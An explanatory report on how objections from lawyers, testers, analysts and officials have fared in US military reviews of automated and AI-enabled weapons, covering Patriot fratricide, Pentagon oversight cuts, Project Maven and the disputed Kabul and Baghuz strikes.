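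An Army board of inquiry criticised training that emphasised "rote drills" over critical thinking. It also recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thought this unfair, since the crews had done what the Army trained them to do and the board was judging with hindsight. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had about a minute to decide whether to fire. A separate inquiry by Britain's Ministry of Defence found that Patriot's criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad and that the aircraft's system for identifying itself as friendly had probably failed.

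Hawley later gave his old paper to the officer who had led the Army's inquiry. A technical specialist on the investigating team told Hawley that the paper had "predicted everything that happened to Patriot" in the war. This is Hawley's own account, and people tend to remember their successful forecasts. But Hawley, a psychologist, had identified the mechanism and warned about it, and the Army's own operational tests before the war had produced similar incidents.

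The Army also had good reason to keep automatic mode, because Patriot needed it to stop ballistic missiles. Hawley accepts that a large missile attack could overwhelm operators who insisted on controlling every shot. He also says that specialists like him can predict the kinds of errors that will occur much better than their timing or number. In 1992 a commander would have had to weigh that imprecise risk against the threat of Scuds, which had recently killed American soldiers.

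After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing on their own authority, even in self-defence. This effectively took Patriot out of the war, because a ballistic missile could land before permission arrived, but there were no more missiles to intercept. The Air Force still controlled permission to fire when Hawley wrote in 2017. The Army also added oversight of firing decisions, used incidents like those of 2003 in training and taught crews to question the computer's classifications.

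According to Hawley, the Army did not substantially lengthen training for Patriot crews or keep soldiers in these jobs long enough to become truly proficient. Similar errors continued to occur in tests of new Patriot software. He attributes part of the problem to late testing, because most serious evaluation takes place when the design is nearly finished and there is rarely time or money to change it. He also found that a requirement for "positive human control" had little effect, because officials thought little more than "a warm body at the system's control station" was enough to satisfy it.

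### The dismissal of the top lawyers

Hawley was ignored, but he kept his job. In February 2025 Hegseth fired the top lawyers of the Army and the Air Force, Lieutenant Generals Joseph Berger and Charles Plummer. Some accounts count three dismissals, but the Navy's top lawyer had already resigned, according to *People Are Very Scared* (2025) on Military.com. *Will TJAG Firings Diminish the Import of Military Legal Advice?* in Air & Space Forces Magazine quotes Hegseth as saying he wanted lawyers who give "sound constitutional advice" and do not try to be "roadblocks to anything".

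A reviewer who finds a weapon unlawful is supposed to block it, though a defense secretary can reasonably want lawyers who help commanders find a lawful way to act. The senators who protested argued that the dismissals violated the statute on independent advice. The passage they quoted protects a lawyer's ability to give advice but does not expressly protect the lawyer's job.

Nothing public links the dismissals to a dispute over weapons or AI. ABC 17 News reported that Berger's office had tried to discuss the legal basis of mass firings with an official, who would speak only to the Army's top civilian lawyer. A social media account had also accused Berger of breaching Hegseth's policy against diversity programmes, but the Army denied the accusation. The dismissals are likely to affect weapons reviews indirectly. Berger and Plummer headed the lawyers who carry out those reviews, and the lawyers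 now know that a reputation for obstruction can end a career. Outsiders cannot tell whether this has changed any review.

The ABA Journal's *Used, Abused, Sidelined* reports that more than 30 former military lawyers have since formed a working group that publishes statements and legal briefs. They can speak more freely than serving lawyers, but they no longer take part in the reviews.

### The cut to the test office

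On 27 May 2025 Hegseth ordered the operational test office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military staff and one senior leader. It had 82 civilians and 12 military staff before the order, according to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025). Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives a higher starting figure of 126 civilian posts, 106 of them filled. By January 2026 the office had 45 authorised civilian posts, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor.

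In his memo, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), Hegseth attributes the cut to "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of weapons. He expected the cut to save more than $300 million a year. The members of Congress complained in their August 2026 letter that the Pentagon had still supplied no analysis to justify the cut, and noted that the office's unclassified annual reports had disappeared from its website by 31 July.

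The number of programmes under the office's oversight fell from 265 in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025. It had not been below 237 in the previous four years. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that some programmes had finished testing, the Pentagon had cancelled or merged others, and the office had decided that some no longer needed oversight, so staff cuts do not explain the whole drop. POGO's *Pentagon Cuts to DOT&E Could Endanger Troops* notes that the Army's new rifle was among the programmes dropped.

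The remaining staff told GAO that they had to oversee more programmes, some in unfamiliar fields, and that troops could receive weapons with undocumented faults. They have an interest in defending their office, but GAO also concluded that the cut had reduced the office's capacity. Ending a support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. The office also lost its senior civilian deputies, who had ranked roughly with two-star generals in dealings with the services. However, GAO found that the reorganisation had streamlined some processes.

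These totals understate the risk to AI systems. According to Military Times, the office abolished its directorate for strategic initiatives, policy and emerging technologies. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a nonprofit that had supported the office under the interrupted contract, describes a research portfolio of the same name in *Strategic Initiatives, Policy, and Emerging Technologies*. The portfolio included methods for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. The office therefore appears to have lost expertise in AI less than six months after issuing its manual on the subject. In its *2025 Annual Report*, DOT&E nevertheless promises that testers will keep pace with AI and autonomy.

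Fast-track programmes are another gap. As of February 2026, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on the Pentagon's "middle tier" pathway for fielding equipment quickly. Staff feared that the services would use this pathway to avoid operational tests. If an AI-enabled weapon uses it without being on the oversight list, the director cannot reject the weapon's test plan. The audit did not identify any weapon, with or without AI, that had reached troops with a fault the office would otherwise have caught. Such a fault might take years to emerge, and reduced testing makes it less likely to be found.

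Congress has defended the office since the cut by requiring the defense secretary to request enough money for the director to fulfil the office's legal duties. Although the secretary cannot abolish an office created by law, he can leave it with too few people to do its work. Congress learns of the consequences partly from the staff who remain.

### The complaint about delay

Hegseth defended the wider overhaul of weapons buying in November 2025 by saying, "We mean to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk." In other words, the Pentagon would accept more failed purchases so that troops would not have to fight without the equipment they needed. In Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'*, former defence officials said that cutting the test office could get weapons into service faster but risked losing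 independent oversight.

One of the best examples of harmful delay comes from the Iraq war, when combat units urgently requested MRAPs, armoured vehicles built to survive roadside bombs. The Washington think tank CNAS (2018), which also published Hawley's essay, reports that the requests sat in the Pentagon for two years until Defense Secretary Robert Gates intervened. Meanwhile, bombs were killing soldiers in vehicles with weaker armour. CNAS blames the standard buying process and does not single out lawyers or testers.

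The example does show a problem with judging equipment only against its specifications. Troops compare a new vehicle with the one they already have, and a flawed MRAP could still be much safer than a Humvee. A tester who reports only the flaws can make waiting look safer than it is. But a flawed automated weapon can also kill people outside the unit that wanted it, as happened to the Tornado's crew.

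Involving testers earlier could reduce delay and risk. In December 2025 GAO recommended including them in the planning of weapons purchases and testing designs repeatedly during development. This would also address Hawley's complaint that tests come too late to change anything. The Pentagon agreed with seven of GAO's 13 recommendations, partly agreed with five and rejected one. According to Senator Warren's office, the Pentagon had not addressed any of them by August 2026. Testing earlier and more often would require more testers at the start of each programme, but the Pentagon's independent test office now has far fewer than before.

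## Arguing inside a programme: Project Maven

Lawyers and testers judge a weapon from outside the programme that builds it, but objections also come from within the programme and from the offices that will have to use its product or pay for it. Project Maven has an unusually full public record of these objections. Robert Work, then deputy secretary of defense, founded Maven in April 2017 to find objects in drone video. It began with six people under an Air Force general, Jack Shanahan, according to an early article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists. Colonel Drew Cukor, a Marine intelligence officer, ran it day to day until late 2021. Its main product, the Maven Smart System, now serves every US combatant command (the headquarters that run operations in a region or in a field such as space), and American forces have used it against Iran.

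Much of this record comes from Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who spoke to Cukor every Friday for a year. Manson (2026) writes in *Inside the rise of Project Maven and AI warfare*, an excerpt from her book *Project Maven*, that Cukor's colleagues both admired and feared him. Kraus (2026) reviews the book in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* and finds it even-handed, but notes that leaders of military projects usually try to control what reporters learn.

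### Cukor's case for speed

Cukor told Manson that the problem with war had always been the humans: "They're materially corrupt, inefficient, and they get tired." His complaint came from his experience in Afghanistan. When US forces seized Kandahar airport in the months after the September 11 attacks, he and a young Marine brought a computer that filled a helicopter seat and proved useful mainly as a heater. A decade later, he helped bring in data software from Palantir, an American analytics company. According to Kraus, the software showed that US forces had raided one location at least 20 times.

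Cukor thought the United States had sophisticated weapons but primitive intelligence records, and that this mismatch killed civilians, allies and American troops. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* quotes his estimate that analysts used to spend 97 percent of their time assembling data and 3 percent analysing it. Even the assembled data was more than people could look at. An executive at Maxar, a satellite company, told CSIS in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

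Cukor's most disputed decision was to send barely tested software to war zones. He argued that troops had to use the software before it was reliable, because otherwise it would not improve and they would not learn when to trust it. He admitted that others thought the early AI was no better than "a bag of potato chips", as Manson recounts in Texas Public Radio's *The secret campaign within the Pentagon to bring AI into combat* (2026). He told his staff not to break the law but minded much less if they broke policy.

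This argument is stronger than it sounds, because the team at first ran the algorithms alongside operations without using them to direct anything. A wrong label at that stage took up some of an analyst's attention but killed no one. The argument weakens as the software becomes more useful, because people check a tool less once they rely on it, as John Hawley had warned about the Patriot air-defence system.

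Cukor's supporters also blame delay for deaths. In August 2021, during the withdrawal from Kabul, an American drone strike killed ten civilians. Maven had played no part in it. A member of the Maven team later wrote that the ten would have lived if resistance at Google had not delayed the use of AI on drone video. Nobody can check this claim, which assumes that a model would have recognised the civilians and that the crew would have trusted its output. Another team member told Manson that "the machine can't be worse than a human", which the project's early results contradict.

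### The analysts who switched it off

The armed services gave Maven little help at first. The team therefore turned to a commander in Somalia whom one member knew, partly because a failure there would attract less attention. It got its algorithms to a base at Baledogle by the end of 2017, the deadline Work had set.

The drone analysts there soon stopped using the software and disconnected it. Manson explained why to Hendrix (2026) in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*. The software examined each still frame of video separately and could detect an object in one frame but miss it in the next, so its labels flickered on and off. It also labelled everything in view, and it labelled trees as people, rocks as buildings and, once, a cloud as a school bus. Developers had first trained some of the models on commercial images, including pictures of wedding cakes and bridal veils.

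The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article, written soon after the project began, reported "strong praise" from users and called Maven's success "frankly incredible". Both accounts may be accurate about different users, but the difference between them shows how easily a programme can look popular from Washington while the people meant to use it ignore it.

The Maven team responded by sending someone who knew drone analysis to work beside the analysts as free labour, persuade them to try again and let them influence the design. One question was whether the software should outline a person with a box or cover them with a coloured blob, which might hide a weapon on their shoulder. During a live raid, the algorithm detected someone hiding in bushes whom no analyst had noticed. On another occasion, people watching a drone feed took about 40 seconds to see a farmer crossing a field that US forces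 were about to strike. They called off the strike in time, but the algorithm had detected the farmer much sooner.

These successes won over some sceptics, though more than half of the software's detections were still wrong. A high error rate is tolerable if a person checks every label and the alternative is to miss the farmer, but it would be disastrous if the labels went straight to a weapon. Maven spread to more than 60 sites in 2018, but many of its intended users remained reluctant, according to Kraus.

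In Maven's early years, the analysts in Somalia probably changed it more than any formal objector did. They could not cancel it, but the team needed them, and they could go back to their old screens. In Hirschman's terms, this was exit from a tool, and it forced the team to listen. Exit is less realistic once a single system holds the video, the maps, the list of available weapons and the orders.

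### Disputes over targeting and contracts

Cukor was already planning such a system. He wanted a digital map on which an operator could click a white dot, take its coordinates and attack. Manson recalls in *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026) that the plan was controversial within Cukor's own team. At the time, officials were saying publicly that Maven had nothing to do with targeting. Manson concludes that Cukor and his backers had intended to use it for targeting from the start.

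It was not easy to raise moral doubts on the team. One influential member liked to say that people who could build working AI did, while those who couldn't talked about AI ethics. He later explained that he feared badly performing AI more than unethical AI. When a job applicant gave "I want to reduce the non-American population" as a reason for applying, the team reportedly celebrated the answer and offered them the job.

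The Pentagon's senior review offered no other way to object, because it does not cover decision-support software. General Chris Donahue, who used Maven extensively as commander of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, later agreed with Manson that Maven was a weapons system.

Outside pressure came from employees of Google, which was supplying Maven with algorithms. They protested when they learned of the work in 2018, and the company decided not to renew its contract. Maven continued, and Google's algorithms supported operations in Afghanistan until the contract ended in 2019. Another company then maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and ended the work. The protest had two lasting effects inside the Pentagon: Cukor turned to Palantir for his digital map, and soon afterwards the project became exempt from freedom-of-information requests, which made later disputes harder for outsiders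 to follow.

Palantir's role was also disputed. The company had sued the Army in 2016 to get its software considered, and it still had enemies in the Pentagon. Its prototype competed with those of several other organisations, but Manson told Hendrix that Cukor had probably always expected Palantir to win. Cukor spent hours at the company on Friday nights. Some people accused him of favouring it, which he strongly denied, and Manson understands that nobody upheld the complaints.

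The Pentagon's inspector general examined Maven at least twice. The first report, from November 2019, is classified. The second, the Department of Defense Inspector General's *Evaluation of Contract Monitoring and Management for Project Maven* (2022), covered four contracts and a cooperative agreement, none of them awarded directly to Palantir. It found that officials had monitored the work properly but had not documented their monitoring procedures. Project officials produced the missing procedures after a meeting in October 2021, and the inspector general closed the related recommendation.

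The evaluation was a narrow check on Maven. It drew on interviews with people from the Army contracting office, the Army laboratory and Maven itself, but not with analysts or other users, and it did not examine whether the software identified people correctly. It also recorded that Maven's chief, Cukor, was technical monitor for all the contracts and had to verify that contractors met the technical requirements. Cukor most wanted the algorithms in use, so he was also a principal judge of a product he was promoting, although an Army laboratory official supervised the contracts with him.

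### Admiral Whitworth's objections

Vice Admiral Frank Whitworth had unusual authority to question Maven. He had been intelligence director of SEAL Team 6 and sat on the military's targeting committee for nearly two decades. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq he was in charge of mobile targets, which he called one of the hardest jobs he had ever done. Manson described Whitworth's change of mind in an excerpt for WIRED. Hvylya, a Ukrainian news site that summarised the excerpt, reports that he spent years doubting whether Maven was worth its billion-dollar price. He also worried about who would be accountable, whether the system kept adequate records, and whether AI was skipping crucial steps in targeting. His confrontation with Cukor in a meeting became legendary in the Pentagon.

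The worry about skipped steps concerned Maven's purpose as well as a fault in it. Manson told Hendrix that Cukor spent much of his effort trying to "go around intelligence and deliver AI straight to operations". Cukor thought the barrier between analysts and operators caused fatal mistakes. But removing it also removes the analysts' check on each target, unless someone builds that check into the new process.

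Records matter for a similar reason. After a mistaken strike, investigators need to know which image the identification relied on, who confirmed it and when. Without records, they cannot tell whether to correct the algorithm, the analyst or the commander, and everyone involved can blame the software.

Whitworth became director of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency (NGA), which interprets satellite and aerial images, in June 2022. By then the Pentagon had decided to give Maven a permanent home. The Joint Requirements Oversight Council, a group of senior officers who approve military needs, had supported the move in a memorandum by October 2021. The under secretary for intelligence chose the NGA to take over Maven's work on images. The Pentagon's chief digital and AI office paid for the Maven Smart System's licences and managed its work with text.

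In August 2024 Whitworth told reporters at the Defense Writers Group (2024) that when Maven's staff first briefed him as director, he "asked hard questions mainly about stewardship and return on investment". Cukor had left the project before that briefing, so it was probably not the famous meeting between the two men. Whitworth's account of his doubts is also milder than Manson's and emphasises money. By the time he spoke to the reporters, he was one of Maven's most prominent supporters.

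His agency and the software's designers answered his four doubts unevenly.

| Doubt | Answer | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Cost | NGA's part of Maven became a programme of record, with a formal place in the budget, after a further review by the requirements council | Its budget has been classified, so outsiders cannot judge its value |
| Accountability | The commander stays accountable and Maven only aids the decision | A commander can be accountable for a recommendation that nobody had time to check |
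| Records | Analysts store observations in a searchable archive, and the Maven Smart System tags its data | Only an investigation of a mistaken strike would show whether this is enough |
| Skipped steps | NGA began to accredit models and to train the people who build and use them | People take part in fewer steps than before |

Accreditation was Whitworth's most distinctive contribution. He announced a trial of it at the August 2024 meeting and explained it in more detail in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Transforming Terrain*, a public interview held shortly before the change of administration in January 2025. He modelled it on the military's graded procedure for estimating civilian harm. At the first level, assessors check a model's documentation, its training process and its builders' qualifications. At the second they look at its training data, and at the third they compare its outputs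 with its inputs. Whitworth did not expect any model to reach the fourth level for a while.

A commander can therefore check how much scrutiny a model has had before relying on it, and Whitworth said his agency would expect an accredited model for its own identifications. But a high grade does not establish that a particular building is a depot or put an analyst back into the process. The scheme covers only models that work with images and maps, so it excludes the language models since added to the Maven Smart System. NGA's training course, which ends with a signed pledge to use AI responsibly, is even easier to satisfy than accreditation.

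The doubt about skipped steps got the weakest answer. Manson studied the 18th Airborne Corps's process in 2023 and 2024 and counted six points at which people took part in a decision that could lead to a strike. Computers were replacing people at three of them, and at one a person was becoming a supervisor. A human still made the final decision. One officer described agreeing with the algorithm's conclusions in quick succession: "Accept. Accept. Accept." CSIS argues that the system speeds up targeting without loss of rigour because people validate the labels, but that depends on what the officer looks at before accepting each one.

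Whitworth kept pointing out problems after he came to support the programme. In 2024 he complained that Maven's computing capacity was stuck at the level of 2016 or 2017 while the number of models grew. He warned that teaching the software to recognise objects was "an additional tax" on analysts who still had all their other work to do. He also warned that enemies would try to corrupt the training data, and he relied on people with decades of experience to notice when that happened. He had earlier doubted that Maven deserved the resources it had, but he was now arguing for more.

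### What the performance figures measure

Maven's reputation changed most during the war in Ukraine. When Russia invaded in February 2022, the algorithms were poor at recognising tanks and had not adapted to snow. The 18th Airborne Corps, which had been testing the Maven Smart System since 2020, sent people to Europe to help identify targets. Contractors retrained the models overnight on new images, including pictures of the tank column heading for Kyiv. By May the corps was often passing "points of interest" to the Ukrainians, a name chosen to avoid calling them targets. It sent 70 on some days and 267 on its busiest day, according to Kraus.

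The best-known comparison comes from the corps's Scarlet Dragon exercises of 2023 and 2024. An assessment quoted by CSIS found that about 20 people using the Maven Smart System could match the performance of the targeting cell for urgent targets in the 2003 Iraq war, which had more than 2,000 staff. Even if the comparison is generous, that is unlikely to account for all of a hundredfold difference. But an exercise does not reproduce the confusion of a war, and the assessment does not give an error rate. A cell of 20 also has far fewer people who might notice that something is wrong, which is a problem for anyone who relies on internal dissent.

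Other figures also measure volume. An NGA official told Manson that computer vision had raised the number of targets the US could hit in a day from under 100 to 1,000, and that language models had raised it to 5,000. These numbers measure capacity and come from an agency with a stake in Maven. Defense Daily's *Maven Speeding Ability To Comb Through Imagery, NGA's Whitworth Says* reports that analysts sorted through 40 percent more images in a year with Maven's help. Whitworth counted 20,000 active users in Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). CSIS estimates that Maven now has about 80,000, but it extrapolated this number from Palantir's claim that users double every six months.

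There appears to be no later public accuracy figure to compare with the early one, when most detections were wrong. Accuracy depends heavily on the task. Whitworth compared his agency's work with an airport camera that recognises travellers. A traveller's face fills about 80 percent of the picture and the traveller wants to be recognised, while an object in a satellite image may fill 0.00002 percent and its owner is trying to hide it. At sea, Maven's algorithms could sometimes identify Chinese destroyers, but they could lose track when spray hit a drone boat's lens. Drone makers preferred their own software, and Manson says target recognition on these drones has not succeeded.

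### Why the doubters came round

The best explanation for why ordinary users changed their minds is that the tool improved. Maven had the deputy secretary's support from its first day, yet analysts in Somalia switched it off and the services avoided it. If pressure from above had been enough, users would have adopted it in 2017. They did so later, after the software had found people whom analysts missed and contractors had retrained it for Ukraine. Part of the improvement was addressing the analysts' objections, since clutter and flickering were performance problems.

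Whitworth's shift to supporting Maven is harder to explain because several things changed at about the same time. Maven was proving useful in Ukraine when he took over the agency in June 2022. He soon became responsible for part of it and could then impose the budget discipline and standards he had wanted. The Pentagon had also met some of his objections, particularly on cost. He announced the accreditation scheme only after he had become a supporter, so the scheme cannot have first persuaded him, though he may have supported Maven on the understanding that he could add such checks.

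Whitworth also had more to lose by resisting Maven once he was the director responsible for it. A critic on a targeting committee can ask whether a system is worth a billion dollars and lose nothing if it fails, but the director who owns it has to defend it. Whitworth had what he called "really happy four-star commanders" using Maven. No public evidence suggests that anyone threatened him, or that the Pentagon punished anyone for doubting the system. His new job would have been enough to change his incentives, and it also gave him information that he had lacked as a critic. The public evidence does not show how much each of these influenced him.

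Future sceptics will face a more established programme. On 9 March 2026 Deputy Secretary of Defense Steve Feinberg ordered that the Maven Smart System become a programme of record in its own right. He moved its oversight entirely to the chief digital and AI office and called AI-enabled decision-making "the cornerstone" of the Pentagon's plan to connect its sensors and commanders. The budget request for fiscal 2027 includes $2.3 billion for the Maven Smart System and a related network. Sceptics could still change how the system works, but if they opposed having it at all, they would now threaten other plans and budgets as well.

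Palantir still divides the Defense Department, according to Manson, and several people with military experience told her they suspect that fighting through screens makes killing feel less morally serious. In April 2025 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had no framework to guide its wider plan for connecting sensors and commanders, and did not track progress towards concrete goals. Jim Mattis, a former defense secretary, has said that "targetry" is no substitute for strategy. Cukor, who has left the military for a bank, told Manson that the technology had "dark parts" and asked whether Americans were its best custodians.

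Maven's supporters also disagree about where it should lead. Whitworth told the Council on Foreign Relations that autonomous targeting was "certainly not an American way of war for offensive operations". Donahue expects that "ultimately all this stuff will become automated". If Donahue is right, Whitworth's answer on accountability will no longer apply, because it depends on a commander making the decision.

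## Objecting to drone strikes before and after the shot

The best-documented American disputes over drone strikes arose in Pakistan, Syria and Afghanistan between 2011 and 2021. People made the decisions in these cases, and no public evidence suggests that software chose any of the targets. The disputes are relevant to automation because they show how objections fared in the review process before AI sped it up.

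### The checks before a strike

To identify the target of a planned strike, analysts may watch it by drone for days or weeks, and they compare the video with other intelligence to tell fighters from civilians. American forces generally need "reasonable certainty" that a target is legitimate, but the Department of Defense Inspector General (2026) found that commands still lacked common standards for identification. The inspector general also doubted that the Joint Staff had properly standardised the terms for levels of certainty, though the Joint Staff disagreed. When an analyst calls a target "probable", the commander may therefore infer less doubt than the analyst meant.

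Planners estimate the harm to civilians by working out how far from the impact the weapon could injure people and looking for homes, schools and other civilian buildings within that radius. If they find any, they consider a smaller bomb, a different fuse or another time of day. If civilians would still be at risk, they use the type of building and the number of people usually inside it at that hour to estimate how many would die. The estimate assumes that the analysts identified the target correctly, so if they mistake a family's car for a car bomb, it leaves out the family.

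A military lawyer advises on whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive compared with the military advantage. The estimate of civilian deaths also helps determine who must approve the strike. A commander in the field can often approve one that is expected to harm few or no civilians, while a riskier one goes to a general or the defense secretary. Sending a strike to a higher level takes time but involves more people who might object. In *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026), more than a dozen current and former national security personnel say the Trump administration lowered the approval level for lethal force and broadened the categories of targets.

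Troops can skip much of this review if they or their allies are in imminent danger. The exception is necessary, because soldiers under fire can't wait for a lawyer. But the rules in Syria also let them invoke self-defence against anyone showing "hostile intent", which in some cases could mean driving a car miles from friendly forces. The military justified both the Kabul and the Baghuz strikes as self-defence.

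### The ambassador and the CIA

The CIA ran its own drone campaign in Pakistan. In "signature strikes", it attacked groups of men whose behaviour suggested they were militants, often without knowing their names. This let it attack fighters who hid their identities, but armed men travelling together in the border region might also have been tribesmen with no part in the war.

Cameron Munter, who became US ambassador to Pakistan in late 2010, wanted the CIA to use signature strikes more judiciously, according to The Express Tribune, a Pakistani newspaper. Formally, he had to approve every planned drone attack, and if Munter disagreed, the CIA director could appeal to him, according to Aaj English TV, a Pakistani broadcaster.

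In March 2011, that power proved weaker than it had looked. Pakistan had just released Raymond Davis, a CIA contractor who had killed two Pakistanis, and the CIA planned to strike the next day. Munter phoned Washington to ask for the strike to be called off. US officials said in the Associated Press article *Timing of U.S. drone strike questioned* that his request reached Leon Panetta, the CIA director, who dismissed it. Pakistan claimed that the strike on 17 March killed 38 civilians.

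Some of the officials said Panetta considered the militants too important to pass up. Others suspected the motive was anger over Davis's imprisonment. A former CIA spokesman who had worked for Panetta told The Daily Beast that the whole account was rumour. The Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, noted that Panetta had at least twice gone ahead despite Munter's objections, including once soon after Senator John Kerry visited Islamabad.

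Munter's plea that March was about timing and diplomacy, so it does not show whether the CIA would have listened to someone who doubted the identification of the targets. The strike led more officials to share that doubt. The Express Tribune reported that Admiral Mike Mullen, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and other military leaders who had favoured aggressive methods began to question them, as did the national security adviser, Tom Donilon.

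President Barack Obama then set up an appeals procedure that gave the State Department more say over strikes, as Opinio Juris' *Inside Executive Branch Policy Discussions on Drone Strikes* (2011) recounts. Munter's objections probably contributed, since the new procedure addressed the problem he had run into. But the White House was also responding to Pakistan's anger and the number of deaths, and Munter had a cabinet secretary to take up his case, which few objectors inside a government have.

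Obama went further in May 2013 with a Presidential Policy Guidance on strikes outside "areas of active hostilities". Officials now had to be nearly certain that the target was present and that no civilian would be killed or injured. The target had to pose a continuing, imminent threat to Americans, and capture had to be infeasible. If the heads of the departments involved could not agree on a proposal, it went to the president, so an objection from one department could force him to decide.

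The 2013 guidance did not ban signature strikes, and it did not cover war zones such as Afghanistan and Syria. The administration also reportedly exempted the CIA's campaign in Pakistan from the imminent-threat requirement. In January 2015 the CIA struck an al-Qaeda compound in the border region and killed two hostages, an American and an Italian, whom its long surveillance had not detected. President Trump replaced the 2013 guidance with looser rules in 2017.

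### Kabul, August 2021

On 26 August 2021 an Islamic State suicide bomber killed 13 American service members and roughly 170 Afghans outside Kabul airport. US forces were days from leaving and expected another attack.

Three days later, intelligence officials spent eight hours tracking a white Toyota Corolla. Its driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. *CIA warned children were possibly present seconds before US missile killed 10* traces the suspicion of him to his brief contact with people at a house that the military linked to Islamic State. The military did not know who he was. Commanders interpreted the rest of his ordinary working day in light of that suspicion, and when he loaded jugs of water into his car, they mistook them for explosives.

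A drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, seven of them children. *Air Force review of Kabul strike that killed 10 civilians*, by Kaufman and Liebermann, reports that video from two minutes before the launch contained evidence of children at the site, which the strike team missed. The CIA noticed that civilians were probably there, possibly including children in the car, but its warning arrived after the launch, seconds before the missile hit.

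Lillis and colleagues could not establish whether the military had told the CIA that a strike was imminent. Mick Mulroy, a former CIA officer and Pentagon official with no first-hand knowledge of the strike, told them that something was "really wrong" if the agency was checking the target and had no way to know that a launch was coming. The field commander could legally order the strike without consulting superiors, so there was no later review at which someone could have raised doubts. No public account appears to describe anyone arguing against the strike in the eight hours before it.

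Central Command, the US command then responsible for Afghanistan, knew within hours that it might have killed civilians, according to the Washington Examiner's *New documents show US knew botched Afghan strike killed civilians within hours*. But senior officers defended the strike for weeks, citing a large second explosion as proof of a bomb in the car. A propane tank behind the car probably caused that explosion. General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous". On 10 September The New York Times published a visual investigation concluding that the victims were civilians. A week later General Frank McKenzie, head of Central Command, admitted the mistake.

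Lieutenant General Sami Said, the Air Force's inspector general, then led an inquiry into the Kabul strike. According to the Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021), his team interviewed 29 people under oath, including 22 who had taken part directly in the strike. Said found confirmation bias, execution errors and poor communication, but no violation of the law of war. In Roll Call's *Pentagon investigator finds no crime in Kabul drone strike* (2021), he describes "an aggregate process breakdown, in which many people are involved". By mid-December it was publicly known that nobody would be punished. Human Rights Watch (2021) called this unsurprising but deeply troubling.

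Coffee or Die's *‘Evidence of a Child’ Visible 2 Minutes Before Kabul Drone Strike* reports that Said defended the strike team by pointing out that he had studied the data for weeks while they had only hours. The team's lack of time is a good reason not to prosecute an analyst, but it is also a reason to assign someone on the team to look for evidence that the target is wrong, since nobody under that pressure is likely to volunteer.

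### Baghuz, March 2019

The dispute over Baghuz, a town in eastern Syria, left a much fuller record of dissent. In March 2019 the last Islamic State fighters in the area were trapped in a camp there with many women and children. A jet bombed the camp, but the dispute centered on what two drones had filmed. Most public information about the objections comes from The New York Times' *How the US hid an airstrike that killed dozens of civilians* (2021).

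On the morning of 18 March, Syrian forces allied with the United States reported that they were under fire and might be overrun. Task Force 9, a classified American special operations unit, looked for the attackers using a drone that filmed in standard definition. One of its officers saw no civilians and called for an airstrike. A second drone was filming the same ground in high definition and sending the video to an air operations centre in Qatar, where analysts could see women, children and two or three armed men. According to Central Command, the task force did not know about the better video. The analysts in Qatar were unaware that a strike was coming.

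An F-15E dropped a bomb on the crowd and, five minutes later, two more on people who were fleeing. An analyst typed, "Who dropped that?" An initial assessment estimated about 70 deaths. When the Times asked in 2021, Central Command said that the strikes had killed 80 people: 16 fighters, four civilians and 60 whom it could not classify, partly because women and children sometimes took up arms. Schogol (2021), in *US military apologizes for misidentifying the bombs*, reports that Central Command also had to correct its claim that two of the bombs were 2,000-pound bombs, because all three were 500-pound bombs.

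Others had already complained about Task Force 9. By late 2018 it was claiming self-defence for about 80 percent of the airstrikes it called in, although its soldiers usually stayed well behind the front. A former task force officer said that CIA officers had told the Pentagon's inspector general that in about ten cases the unit had attacked knowing that civilians would die, and that the inspector general had found all of those strikes legal. The inspector general's report is top secret, so outsiders cannot check its reasoning.

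### Korsak and Tate

Lieutenant Colonel Dean Korsak, the Air Force lawyer on duty in Qatar, suspected a war crime. Pentagon rules required commanders to report any suspected violation of the law of war at once, up to the defense secretary. Korsak also thought the task force was adding details to its strike log to justify a claim of self-defence. Gene Tate, a former Navy officer working as an evaluator in the inspector general's office, later took up Korsak's complaint.

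| Date | What they did | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 18 March 2019 | Korsak told the crews to preserve their video and reported a possible war crime to his commanders | The commanders took no action |
| Soon afterwards | Korsak alerted the Air Force's criminal investigators | A major replied that agents would probably not look into it |
| May 2019 | Korsak wrote to his command's chief legal officer that regulations required an investigation | His superiors did not open one |
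| August 2019 | Korsak filed a complaint with the inspector general's hotline | Tate's team interviewed him and found the allegation "extremely credible" |
| August 2019 to January 2020 | Tate's team pressed its supervisors to alert the defense secretary and criminal investigators, and drafted a memo to do so | The deputy inspector general overseeing the team did not sign it |
| 2020 | The team finished a broader report on how the military reports civilian casualties | The office cut every mention of Baghuz during editing |
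| October 2020 | Tate had become openly critical of the office's leaders | The office forced him out and security escorted him from the building, by his account |
| May 2021 | Tate sent the Senate Armed Services Committee a ten-page letter | The committee contacted Korsak, who replied by email, but Tate was still waiting for a call in November |
| November 2021 | Tate spoke to the Times about unclassified matters | The Times published on 13 November, and the defense secretary ordered a new review on 29 November |

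A spokesperson for the inspector general's office disputed Tate's version. She said the office had alerted Central Command soon after the hotline complaint and had notified criminal investigators in October 2020, 14 months after the complaint.

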